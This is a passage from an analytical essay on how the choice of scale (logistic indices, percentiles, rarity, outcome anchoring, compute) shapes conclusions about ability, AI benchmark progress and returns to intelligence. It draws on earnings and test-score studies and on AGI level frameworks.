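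Using data up to December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. An estimate from September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Fifteen points is three quarters of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Under the logistic formula, a steady rise multiplies the best model's odds on a given benchmark (the share of problems solved divided by the share missed) by the same factor each year. The factor is larger for benchmarks with steeper slopes. In the units of the 2025 paper, the best models gained 0.55 a year, which multiplies the odds on WinoGrande by 1.7.

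A steady rise of 15 points a year does not mean that AI models gain an equal amount of intelligence each year. If we replace *C* with e^*C*, every prediction stays the same, but the straight line becomes exponential growth of about 73% a year. The index also doesn't measure what anyone produces with the models, so its steady rise doesn't show how fast they become more useful.

The data do not establish the logistic form either. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which a benchmark score rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%, and this formula predicted held-out scores about as well. On a single benchmark, the logistic formula makes the capability gain from a score of 80% to 95% slightly larger than the gain from 50% to 80%, while the straight line makes it half as large. Using other benchmarks reduces the difference between the formulas, since a model that scores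 95% on an easy benchmark will score in the middle range on a harder one.

Claims that progress has sped up depend more heavily on the spacing. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with the best models gaining 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. They treat such results with caution because their method found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Even with better statistics, the result would still depend on the spacing. If we relabel the index so that steps above the April 2024 level count for half as much, the models stay in the same order but the acceleration disappears. The harder benchmarks would then have steeper slopes, which is the pattern that Lord disliked, but the formula allows each benchmark its own slope. Only benchmarks that span the break could provide evidence against the new labels, because their curves would no longer be quite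 logistic.

The relative sizes of the jumps between models also depend on the scale. The estimates for GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.01, 1.62 and 2.61, so the step to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the step to GPT-4, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later change less noticeable, and that the scores for early models are sparse. On the e^*C* scale the later step is 3.7 times as large as the earlier one, and if each unit above GPT-4 counts for half as much, the later step is the smaller of the two.

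## What changes when ability is counted in percentiles or ranks?

Latent-trait models don't settle how far apart levels of ability are, but people who disagree about the spacing usually agree about the order. A natural alternative is therefore to report only someone's place in the order, as when we call a person a top-10% programmer or a one-in-a-thousand mathematician. But a researcher who plots output against place still has to space the places along an axis, and the two usual ways of doing so can make the curve for the same data bend in opposite directions.

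### Equal numbers of people

On a percentile scale, equal steps cover equal numbers of people. Suppose again that a test ranks people perfectly, and that output is lognormal with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1. Output then rises by 0.29 from the 50th percentile to the 60th, by 1.28 from the 80th to the 90th, and by 6.6 from the 90th to the 99th, though that last step is one percentile shorter.

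The slope of output against percentile is 1 divided by the density of people at that level of output, so the curve bends upward wherever people get scarcer as output rises. A small increase in output moves someone up many percentile points where many people produce similar amounts, but almost none where few people do.

For this lognormal, density is highest at an output of 0.37, which is the 16th percentile. Plotted against percentile, output is convex above that point and concave below it. Output rises by 0.18 from the 1st percentile to the 10th, but only by 0.15 from the 10th to the 20th. Plotted against IQ, the same output is convex at every level.

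The upward bend at the top can appear without skew, so it isn't by itself evidence of increasing returns. Suppose men's heights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm. The man at the 60th percentile is 1.8 cm taller than the man at the 50th, while the man at the 99th is 7.3 cm taller than the man at the 90th.

A weaker correlation between IQ and log output makes the curve less steep, as it does on the IQ scale. At a correlation of 0.5, average output rises by 0.20, 0.55 and 1.9 over the same three steps, and the curve is convex above the 31st percentile. At 0.3, output rises by 0.12, 0.29 and 0.85, and the curve is convex above the 38th percentile.

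### One in N

People often describe exceptional ability by its rarity. Someone is "one in *N*" if 1/*N* of the population is at least as good, so the median person is one in 2 and the person at the 99th percentile is one in 100.

The Pareto distribution has a simple formula on this scale. If the lowest output is 1 and the tail exponent is *a*, the share of people who produce more than *y* is *y*^(−*a*). Setting this share equal to 1/*N* gives

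*y* = *N*^(1/*a*).

This curve is concave if *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, the person who is one in 100 produces 10, the person who is one in 200 produces 14.1 and the person who is one in 300 produces 17.3, so the gains shrink from 4.1 to 3.2. A Pareto distribution has a finite average only if *a* is greater than 1, so any Pareto output with a finite average is concave in rarity. This includes the incomes that Pareto studied, whose exponents were all above 1.

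The lognormal output is also concave in rarity. The table lists four people in order of increasing IQ and shows the gain in output from each person to the next, divided by the difference between them on each of three scales.

| IQ | Percentile | One in *N* | Output | Gain per IQ point | Gain per percentile point | Gain per unit of *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 1.0 | | | |
| 115 | 84.1 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
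| 130 | 97.7 | 44 | 7.4 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 145 | 99.87 | 741 | 20.1 | 0.85 | 5.9 | 0.018 |

The three steps of 15 IQ points cover 34, 14 and 2 percentile points, but 4, 38 and 697 units of *N*. Each unit of *N* is one more person a recruiter would have to examine, on average, to find someone this good. If a company pays a fixed price for each candidate it screens, the table's last column is the return on its money, which falls steeply. This is a sensible use of the scale, though it measures the cost of finding ability rather than the amount of ability.

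When people compare "one in a thousand" with "one in a million" in conversation, they are usually counting zeros, which puts the logarithm of *N* on the axis. Each equal step is then a tenfold increase in rarity. With *a* = 2, Pareto output is 3.2, 10 and 32 for people who are one in 10, 100 and 1,000, so output, which is concave in *N*, is convex in log *N*.

### No room above the best person

Percentiles stop at 100. If the best of 1,000 workers doubles her output, her percentile doesn't change, because she was already ahead of the other 999. If the median worker raises his output by 5% and passes about 20 people, he gains about two percentile points. Rarity has the same limit, because nobody in a group of 1,000 can be rarer than one in 1,000. IQ scales seem to go further only because their publishers extend the normal curve beyond the people they tested.

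The top of a percentile graph is crowded long before this limit. Researchers usually sort people into 100 groups and plot each group's average. In the lognormal example, average output is 8.8 in the 99th group and 15.2 in the 100th. The last group contains everyone with an output of 10.2 or more, so the graph can't show whether the curve keeps rising within it.

### Earnings in Finland and Norway

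Much of the best evidence about ability and pay comes in percentiles. In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö sorted men by earnings and found that ability rises most steeply near the top of the earnings distribution (replication files: Terviö and Bratsberg 2024).

An ordinary association produces an upward bend at the top of a percentile axis. If ability and log earnings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, the average ability of men at earnings percentile *p* is 0.4 × *z*(*p*), where *z*(*p*) is the position of that percentile on the normal curve.

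| Earnings group | Average ability, in SDs from the mean |
|---|---|
| Bottom 1% | −1.07 |
| 10th percentile | −0.51 |
| 30th percentile | −0.21 |
| 50th percentile | 0 |
| 70th percentile | 0.21 |
| 90th percentile | 0.51 |
| Top 1% | 1.07 |

The curve is flattest at the median, bending up above it and down below it. Because the two halves mirror each other, median earners would be as far above the bottom group as they are below the top one. But in Finland and Norway, the upper gap was about 1 standard deviation and the lower one only about 0.5, which implies that the association is about twice as strong in the upper half of the earnings distribution as in the lower half.

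We can also state the inequality without relying on the spacing of the test scores, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change how often one person outscores another. If scores within each earnings group are roughly normal, with the spreads that Terviö reported for Finland, a randomly chosen top earner outscores a randomly chosen median earner about 78% of the time, and a median earner outscores someone from the bottom group about 62% of the time. With a steady correlation of 0.4 between scores and earnings, both figures would be about 79%.

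Part of the inequality may come from the misrecorded earnings that Terviö suspected at the bottom, and missing test scores could also contribute. The military had scores for about 85% of men above the 30th earnings percentile but only 69% of men in the bottom tenth, probably because the men it exempted from service tended to earn little later. If the extra missing men would have scored one standard deviation below the men who took the test, including them would lower the bottom group's average by about 0.19 standard deviations. The gap would then grow from 0.5 to about 0.7, still well short of 1.

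The weak association extends beyond the poorest men. Terviö found that average ability was roughly flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings, apart from the dip at the very bottom. With a correlation of 0.4, it would have risen by 0.4 standard deviations between the 10th and 40th percentiles. Ability still varies a lot within any earnings group. A man who scored higher than three quarters of the men at the 10th earnings percentile would be only slightly above the median for men at the 80th.

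Terviö also plotted test percentiles against earnings percentiles and called this approach "unit-free". It removes the skew in pay, but percentiles are still units, and a steady association does not give a straight line on these axes. With a correlation of 0.4, men at test percentiles 50, 60, 80, 90 and 99 have average earnings percentiles of 50, 53, 60, 65 and 75, so the line steepens towards the top and, by symmetry, towards the bottom. When Terviö put test percentiles on the horizontal axis, the line steepened at the top and, sharply, among the lowest cognitive scores. Neither bend is a clear departure from a steady association.

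### The Swedish plateau

In Sweden, by contrast, average ability stops rising among high earners. Keuschnigg and colleagues found this plateau after averaging men's pay over 11 years around the age of 40. Their sample contained 59,387 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, according to their description quoted in *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023), a post on the blog Wash Park Prophet.

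The top 1% of the sample is only about 590 men, but the sampling error in their average is about 0.04 standard deviations. A steady correlation of 0.4 would produce a rise of about half a standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top 1%, so sampling error is far too small to explain the absence of such a rise.

The heights of the curves are harder to compare. The Swedish plateau is at "+1 standard deviation", apparently measured from 5, the midpoint of the nine-point ability scale. The men in the sample averaged 5.45, with a standard deviation of 1.98, so a group that averages 7 is one standard deviation above the midpoint but only 0.8 above the average man in the sample. The Finnish and Norwegian figure of 1 standard deviation is the distance from median earners, so it isn't equivalent to the Swedish figure.

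Some kinds of luck, but not all, can make average ability level off at high pay. In the jointly normal model, luck explains most of the variation in pay, yet average ability keeps rising with pay all the way up. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.*, a blog review of the Swedish paper, describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which early success makes later success more likely. People of moderate skill so outnumber those of outstanding skill that the lucky ones among them take many of the top places.

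A small amount of such luck is enough. Suppose that ability and pay correlate at 0.4, and that windfalls then lift one man in 200, chosen at random, into the top 1% of pay. Half the men in that group are now a random sample of the population, so the group's mean ability is about 0.58 standard deviations above the population mean. It would be 1.07 without the windfalls, and it is 0.51 for men at the 90th percentile of pay.

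Keuschnigg and colleagues also found a weaker plateau in occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to their cognitive ability. This is less surprising than the wage result, because most of these jobs require long education, which already selects for ability.

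Nobody has convincingly explained why Sweden differs from its neighbours. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income*, a blog post that compares the studies, suggests that ability matters more later in a career. It finds a bend near the 90th percentile of pay, but no obvious plateau, in the Swedish data for men 20 years into their careers. Career stage is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because the main results for both Sweden and Finland use earnings from around ages 35 to 45.

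The definition of earnings could matter more. Keuschnigg and colleagues ranked men by wages, but Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that ability predicts Swedes' capital income much better than their labour earnings. If able business owners take much of their income as capital gains, a ranking by wages places them too low. Terviö considered this as an explanation for the difference between Sweden and Finland, but excluding entrepreneurial income from the Finnish data barely changed his results. He also wondered whether future top earners in Sweden had put less effort into the test. He could not think of an economic mechanism that would work so differently in two such similar countries, and he called the contrast a mystery.

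### Ability against pay, and pay against ability

Both studies lead with graphs of how ability varies with pay, but the claim that returns to ability are convex is about how pay, or output, varies with ability. A plateau in the first relationship doesn't imply one in the second.

If two pay groups contain the same mix of abilities, more ability raises a man's chance of being in either group by the same factor. A plateau like the Swedish one therefore means that ability doesn't help determine which top earners earn the most, though it can still help determine who becomes a top earner.

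Suppose a correlation of 0.4 with IQ determines men's chances of entering the top tenth of earners, and pure chance determines who earns what within it. Average ability is then the same at every pay level within the top tenth. But a man's chance of getting there is 8% at IQ 100, 17% at 115, 30% at 130 and 46% at 145. If men in the top tenth earn €100,000 on average and everyone else earns €40,000, average pay at these four IQs is about €44,900, €50,100, €58,000 and €67,900. The gains are €5,200, €7,900 and €9,900, so pay is convex in IQ even though ability has no influence on pay among top earners.

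Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö did examine both directions, and reported that earnings also rise most steeply with ability in the upper tail. But pay depends on how firms and tax systems divide what people produce. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, whom Terviö cites, used a measure closer to output. They matched Finnish test scores to patent filings and found that about 7% of men with the highest score in visual reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median. This curve also steepens near the top. However, becoming an inventor is rare, and the chance of a rare success tends to curve upward against a normed score even when the underlying relationship is linear.

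### Percentile levels for AI

AI researchers adopted percentiles for a similar reason to psychologists, to describe how capable a system is without inventing a unit. In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces these levels with "virtuoso" renamed "exceptional".

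The step from competent to expert covers 40 percentile points, and the step from expert to virtuoso covers 9. On a normal scale the steps are nearly equal, at 1.28 and 1.04 standard deviations. In the lognormal example they add 2.6 and 6.6 units of output. The ladder gives only the order of the levels, so whether progress up it is steady or accelerating depends on which of these scales is used to measure it.

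A system's level also depends on whom it is compared with. *Levels of AGI* compared systems with skilled adults. Its successor from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Suppose 5% of such a sample can program. A system that matches the median programmer is then at the 97.5th percentile of the sample, one that matches the 90th percentile of programmers is at the 99.5th, and one that matches the 99th is at the 99.95th. Three levels from *Levels of AGI* therefore fall within the top 2.5 percentile points of the new scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes looser definitions for leaving "human" unspecified, so that a claim to have beaten humans can depend on choosing a favourable comparison group.

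Burnell and colleagues propose measuring cognition across ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, instead of on a single scale. They would give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty. A system could rank above almost everyone in one faculty and below the median in another.

To get one percentile per faculty, an evaluator first has to combine scores from several tasks, and the result can depend on how those scores are spaced. Suppose a system scores 90 and 35 on two tasks, and a person scores 60 on both. The system has the higher average score, but the person has the higher average logarithm. So someone who chose percentiles to avoid deciding what counts as an equal step must still decide it for each task. Burnell and colleagues mention both a simple aggregation and a latent-trait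 model as ways to combine the scores.

Their highest example is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They considered the stronger requirement that a system match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen people could easily be one in 330 in the population (IQ 141) or one in 20,000 (IQ 158). The "superhuman" level in the older ladder has the same problem, and it also puts a system that barely beats the best human on the same rung as one that beats him by an enormous margin.

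Instead of percentiles, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a scale from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Each score is a weighted share of a checklist the researchers compiled, so the 30-point rise depends on which abilities they listed and how they weighted them. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't distinguish that level from the best human performance, as percentiles can.

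## Can ability be measured by what it produces?

Percentiles rank people but do not measure how far apart they are, and normed scores and latent-trait models set the distances by assumption. Economists often use anchoring, which bases the distances on an outcome that already has a unit, such as earnings or years of schooling.

### How to anchor a test

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang give an example of the method in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013). In the example, researchers have followed many earlier pupils into adulthood. Pupils who scored 10 on a test completed 11 years of education on average, those who scored 11 completed 11.1, those who scored 12 completed 11.3, and those who scored 13 completed 12. These averages become the new scores, so a test score of 13 becomes 12.

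Suppose Sally scores 12 and Billy scores 10, and a year later they score 13 and 12. The gap between them has halved in test points, but in anchored scores it has grown from 0.3 to 0.7 years of education.

In symbols, if *S* is the outcome and *q* a test score, the anchored score is

*s*(*q*) = the average of *S* among people who scored *q*.

If this average rises with *q*, anchoring keeps everyone in the same order and changes only the distances between them. The new distances have meaning only for the chosen outcome. Bond and Lang compare this with temperature, which has equal units as a measure of energy but not of how pleasant the weather is.

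### Anchoring to pay and plotting patents

Anchoring a test to an outcome makes the graph of that outcome against the test score a straight line, just as the four engineers' graph became straight when the second tester used their output as their score. A researcher who anchors a test to pay therefore can't use it to find out whether pay is convex in ability, only whether some other outcome, such as patents, is.

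The table gives invented figures for four IQ levels. The last two columns divide the extra patents at each step by the extra pay, measured first in euros and then in logarithms. (I assume that log pay is equally spread out at every IQ, so that average log pay rises in step with the logarithm of average pay.)

| IQ | Average pay | Patents per 1,000 people | Extra patents per extra €10,000 | Extra patents per extra 0.1 of log pay |
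|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €40,000 | 1.0 | | |
| 115 | €50,000 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 130 | €65,000 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 145 | €90,000 | 5.0 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Patents rise by 1, 1.2 and 1.8 over successive equal steps in IQ, so they are convex in IQ. If we anchor the ability scale to pay in euros, the same patents are concave in ability, because pay rises even more steeply with IQ than patents do. If we anchor it to log pay, they are convex again.

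The spacing of IQ points has no effect on the last two columns, which compare two outcomes for the same people. This is the main advantage of anchoring. But the researcher still has to choose between euros and their logarithms, and Bond and Lang call that choice "essentially a welfare judgment". Someone who thinks a 10% raise is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one would choose logarithms.

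### A gap that grows or shrinks with the scale

Education researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a gap between two groups of children grows over time. Older children are higher on the scale, so the researchers have to compare distances at different points on it, as they would to test for convexity.

Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that Black children in the US start kindergarten only modestly behind White children in reading and fall much further behind by third grade. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, tested whether this widening depends on how the scores are spaced. They searched for the order-preserving rescalings under which the gap grew the least and the most, and for the one that made early scores the best predictors of later ones. They applied each rescaling the same way in every grade.

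They did this for two data sets. The Early Childhood Longitudinal Study followed children who started kindergarten in 1998, and the other survey tested the children of women in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. The table gives the gap in average reading scores, in standard deviations of all scores in that grade.

| Data | Scale | Kindergarten | First grade | Third grade | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
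| Early Childhood Study | Original | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Best prediction | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Children of the Youth Survey | Original | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| | Most growth | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| | Best prediction | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

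In the Early Childhood Study, the scale with the least growth spreads out very low and very high scores and squeezes those in between. The scale with the most growth gives little weight to most differences among low scores. Both are extreme, but test answers can't rule them out. Bond and Lang imagine a test of three skills that children learn in order. If the skills are reciting the alphabet, recognizing letters and reading, the last step is arguably the largest. If they are reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing in Latin, an economist would probably say the first step is the largest.

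The best-prediction scales are more reasonable, but they give conflicting results. The gap still grows in the Early Childhood Study, though only after first grade, and it shrinks slightly in the other survey. The second result is less reliable, because the rescaling used only kindergarten scores, and about 18% of the third-graders scored above the highest of those.

When Bond and Lang compared children with similar family backgrounds in the Early Childhood Study, the kindergarten gap between Black and white children disappeared on every scale, with Black children ahead by 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations.

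The scale may also affect when gaps appear to grow. Early studies found that gaps between richer and poorer children widened over the summer, while work on the Early Childhood Study found that the Black-White gap widened during the school year. *When Does Inequality Grow* (2020) reports that Paul von Hippel and Caitlin Hamrock showed that the test scales behind both findings did not have equal units and were not aligned across grades.

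### The gap in years of education

In their 2013 paper, Bond and Lang anchored the tests in the Youth Survey data to education. They calculated the average education for each score in each grade, using 3,853 children old enough to have finished most of their schooling, and then applied these averages to the full sample of 7,343.

The gap still grew in the initial estimates. Black children's kindergarten scores on a word-reading test predicted 0.20 fewer years of education than White children's did, and their third-grade scores predicted 0.60 fewer. Test error can make a constant gap appear to grow in this way. Suppose the true gap is always one year of education, and half of the variation in kindergarten scores is luck. Children whose scores look two years above average will then typically end up only one year above average, so anchoring scores to education halves every difference, and the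 gap looks like half a year. If only a fifth of the variation in seventh-grade scores is luck, the gap in seventh grade looks like 0.8 years.

Luck largely averages out across a big group, so Bond and Lang divided each gap by the share of the variation that was not luck. They estimated this share with an earlier test, since a child's luck should not carry over to a test two years later. With this correction, the word-reading gap was 0.64 years in kindergarten and 0.68 in seventh grade. The mathematics gap was 1.24 years in kindergarten and 0.89 in seventh grade, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the true gap had narrowed. When they combined three tests, the gap was 0.82 years in kindergarten and changed little afterwards.

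Bond and Lang concluded, in both the original and published (2018) versions of their paper, that test error explained the growing gap in earlier studies more than the choice of scale did. Anchoring helped because it gave them a unit in which to see and correct the error.

But an anchored score is a forecast, not a measure of the skills a child has now. A kindergartner whose score corresponds to earnings of $85,000 at age 45 couldn't necessarily earn that much with what she knows at five. A constant gap means only that each group has developed as its early scores predicted.

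A forecast also depends on what happens after the test. Suppose a government introduces effective reading lessons in second grade for all weak readers. Weak readers then complete more education, so low kindergarten scores predict more education than before. The anchored gap in kindergarten narrows, even though kindergartners read no better than before.

### Anchoring each question

Bond and Lang kept pupils in the order that the test gave them. Eric Nielsen went further in *Test Questions, Economic Outcomes, and Inequality* (2019) by anchoring the individual questions. He used the 105 mathematics and reading questions on the military entrance test that the Youth Survey gave to about 11,000 young people. For each question, he estimated how strongly a right answer predicted a later outcome, such as finishing college, the wage at age 30 or lifetime earnings, holding the answers to the other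 questions fixed. A person's score is the sum of these estimates for the questions they got right.

Anchoring test questions to later outcomes changes people's order as well as the distances between them. Two people with the same number of right answers can have different scores if one of them correctly answered more of the questions that predict pay. Nielsen found that a person's place in the ranking often moved by 10 to 20 percentile points or more. The gap between White and Black test-takers, about one standard deviation on the usual scores, was 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations larger when he anchored to wages and 0.29 to 0.51 larger when he anchored to lifetime earnings. In mathematics, it was 0.17 smaller when he anchored to finishing college.

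Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez (2026), in *The Anatomy of a High-Return Question*, applied the method to about a billion answers from school pupils in Texas. Eighth-graders who got a question right in 1996 earned more a decade later than those who got it wrong, by about 10% for some questions and over 50% for others. The gap between White and Black pupils was 0.55 standard deviations on the usual scores and about 0.8 on the wage-anchored ones. Bruhn, Gilraine and colleagues (2025), in *Do Test Scores Misrepresent Test Results*, also found that answers to individual questions contain information about pupils' outcomes that the total score leaves out.

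Anchoring questions can therefore change which skills a score measures, as well as its scale. If patents rise convexly with this kind of score, they rise convexly with a mixture of skills that the labour market rewards, which may not be the mixture that an IQ test measures.

### How skills build on skills

The choice of scale also affects economists' models of how children's skills develop. In these models, such as the well-known one Flavio Cunha, James Heckman and Susanne Schennach published in 2010, a child's skill next year depends on the child's skill this year and on what parents or schools invest. A central question is whether investment helps children more if they are already skilled.

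A simple version shows how much the answer depends on the scale. Suppose that tutoring adds the same amount of skill for everyone, so that

θ(next year) = θ(this year) + tutoring.

If a unit of tutoring raises every child's skill, θ, by 1, skilled children gain no more than others. But skill can also be measured by *u* = e^θ, which fits any set of test answers equally well. On this scale, a unit of tutoring multiplies skill by 2.7. It takes a weak child from 1 to 2.7 and a strong child from 2.7 to 7.4, so the strong child gains almost three times as much.

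Some conclusions are the same on both scales. The weak child needs one more unit of tutoring than the strong child to reach the same level. The effect of tutoring on adult earnings is also the same, because earnings are measured in dollars whichever scale we use for ability. Suppose average earnings are $30,000, $40,000 and $52,000 at θ = 0, 1 and 2. A unit of tutoring then adds $10,000 to the earnings of a child who starts at 0 and $12,000 to those of a child who starts at 1. But these are gains of 33% and 30%, so which child benefits more depends on whether we count dollars or percentages.

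Cunha, Heckman and Schennach dealt with the problem by tying test scores to adult outcomes. Bond and Lang think this gives the scores a valid reference point, but they didn't know whether tying them to a different reasonable outcome would have changed the results.

Researchers can also affect the answer by scaling skill separately at each age, for example by giving test scores a standard deviation of 1 in every grade. Suppose a programme permanently raises children's scores by 2 points, and the standard deviation grows from 10 points in first grade to 16 in fourth. The gain then falls from 0.2 to 0.125 standard deviations, so it seems to fade although it is still 2 points. Bond and Lang report that Elizabeth Cascio and Douglas Staiger found this effect in real data, but that it was modest.

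Francesco Agostinelli and Matthew Wiswall warned that fixing the scale again at each age can also bias models of skill formation, because once the scale is fixed at the first age, the model may already determine it at later ages. Joachim Freyberger showed that this happens in a popular type of model, where changing the units of a test score can change which investments look best. He also showed that researchers can estimate some effects that matter for policy without fixing the scale in this way.

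### Objections to anchoring

Critics can object that each outcome gives a different scale. In Nielsen's results, three outcomes for the same group of people relate differently to their ordinary test scores. The chance of finishing college rises convexly with the score, because differences among weak pupils hardly affect it. The chance of finishing high school rises concavely, because nearly all strong pupils finish. Log wages rise almost linearly, so wages in dollars rise convexly.

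One reply is that a college admissions officer and an employer can reasonably use different scales because they may want to know about ability for different purposes. I think this is right, but it changes the original claim. "Patents are convex in ability" becomes "patents rise more steeply than pay does as test scores rise", which is a definite claim that could be false.

Another reply is that the choice of anchor sometimes makes little difference. Bond and Lang found no growth in the gap whether they anchored to years of education or to log earnings. But the two anchors were not independent. Most of their sample was too young to have useful earnings data, so they used the average earnings of White men with each level of education.

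Another problem with anchoring ability scores to pay is that pay depends on the market price of skills. In Sattinger's model, the pay curve depends on how capital is spread among firms, so a pay-anchored scale could stretch at the top because a few firms grew, even if nobody's abilities changed. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that the skills most exposed to automation tended to predict higher pay. If automation lowers the pay for those skills, pupils who give the same answers will get lower scores.

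A researcher can deal with this by fixing the prices of one year, as economists do when they measure economic growth in constant prices. Prices may also be fairly stable. In Texas, the ranking of questions by how much more people earned if they answered correctly was almost the same at ages 25, 30 and 35, with a correlation of about 0.95. But this covers only about ten years, and the distances between questions could change even if their ranking did not.

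Pay also reflects more than ability. If employers discriminate against a group, or rich parents help their children into good jobs, anchoring can count the resulting differences in pay as differences in ability. Averaging over everyone with the same score removes influences unrelated to the score, but not family wealth, which tends to be higher for people with higher scores.

Nielsen tried to limit the effect of discrimination by estimating the weights only from White men and applying them to everyone. The weighted answers predicted almost all of the difference in wages between White and Black workers, but only about half of the difference between people from rich and poor families. Family background therefore seems to affect pay in ways that the test doesn't capture. The weights are also not pure measures of skill, since in Texas, questions near the end of the test predicted pay slightly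 better than similar questions near the start, perhaps because they also test stamina.

Finally, anchoring requires many people at each score, and few people have very high scores. Of 10,000 people who take an IQ test, about 13 will score above 145. If their pay averages €90,000 and their log pay has a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of their average pay is about 18%, or €16,000. In the patent example, pay rose by €25,000 between 130 and 145, so the data would be consistent with an anchored distance of €10,000 or €40,000.

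## Can compute, time or money supply a unit of ability?

Anchoring ties ability to the outcomes it produces. With AI models we can also look at the inputs, because a developer knows roughly how much computing went into building one. Compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model), hours and dollars all have a unit and a true zero. If one of them could stand for ability, we could measure the size of a step in ability without a norming sample or a normal curve.

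In his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly compute and data. He also wrote that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

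### Taking intelligence out of the formula

Suppose first that value rises only exponentially with intelligence. Let *R* be the resources, let intelligence be *I* = ln *R*, and let value be e^(*kI*) for some positive number *k*. Then

value = e^(*k* ln *R*) = *R*^*k*,

and intelligence has dropped out. Value is convex in resources if *k* is greater than 1, a straight line if *k* is 1, and concave if *k* is less than 1.

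| Resources | Intelligence (ln *R*) | Value if *k* = 0.6 | Value if *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 16 | 251 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 63 | 3,981 |

In both value columns, value rises exponentially with intelligence, so both curves bend steeply upward. But if *k* is 0.6, the value added per extra unit of resources falls from 0.33 to 0.13 to 0.05 over the three steps. If *k* is 1.2, it rises from 1.6 to 2.6 to 4.1.

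This difference matters to investors. Suppose that $1 billion of spending creates $10 billion of value. With *k* = 0.6, $100 billion creates about $158 billion and $1 trillion creates about $631 billion, so the last $900 billion of spending adds only $473 billion of value. With *k* = 1.2, every tenfold increase in spending multiplies value by about 16, so spending more always pays. Exponential returns to intelligence are therefore not enough on their own to justify endless exponential investment.

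Altman claimed that value rises more than exponentially with intelligence. If value is e^(*cI*²), for example, each unit of intelligence raises value by a larger percentage than the last. With *I* = ln *R*, value equals *R*^(*c* ln *R*), so the exponent grows with resources. Eventually an extra 1% of resources adds more than 1% to value, and from then on value is convex in resources. But the concave range before that can be long. With *c* = 0.05, it runs from about 3 units of resources to about 7,000. Altman's conclusion about investment therefore follows from his premise only if spending has reached the convex part of the curve, and he gave no figures that would show whether it has.

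We can find out whether more spending pays from spending and value alone, both of which have units. If we defined intelligence as the square root of *R*, the investor's returns would be the same, but value would no longer be exponential in intelligence. With *k* = 0.6, value would be intelligence to the power 1.2, a barely convex curve.

But the curve of value against spending reflects both what abler models can do and how cheaply developers can make and run them, so it doesn't show how value rises with ability alone. In the same post, Altman wrote that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, the same money buys more value next year even if each level of AI is no more useful than before. No such curve exists for people, because nobody knows what it costs to make a person with an IQ of 130 instead of 115.

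The logarithm is also only one way to describe how results improve with resources. Developers often measure a language model by its test loss, which shows how badly it predicts text it was not trained on. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as 1 divided by this loss. Accuracy then rises as about the 1/20th power of compute, so ten times the compute makes a model 12% more accurate, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. Over three tenfold steps, accuracy goes from 1 to 1.12, 1.26 and 1.41, which is hard to distinguish from a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. But over twenty steps, the last adds about nine times as much accuracy as the first.

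### Is log compute the natural scale?

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, so researchers often measure effective compute, the training compute that would have been needed to match a model's performance if algorithms had not improved. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

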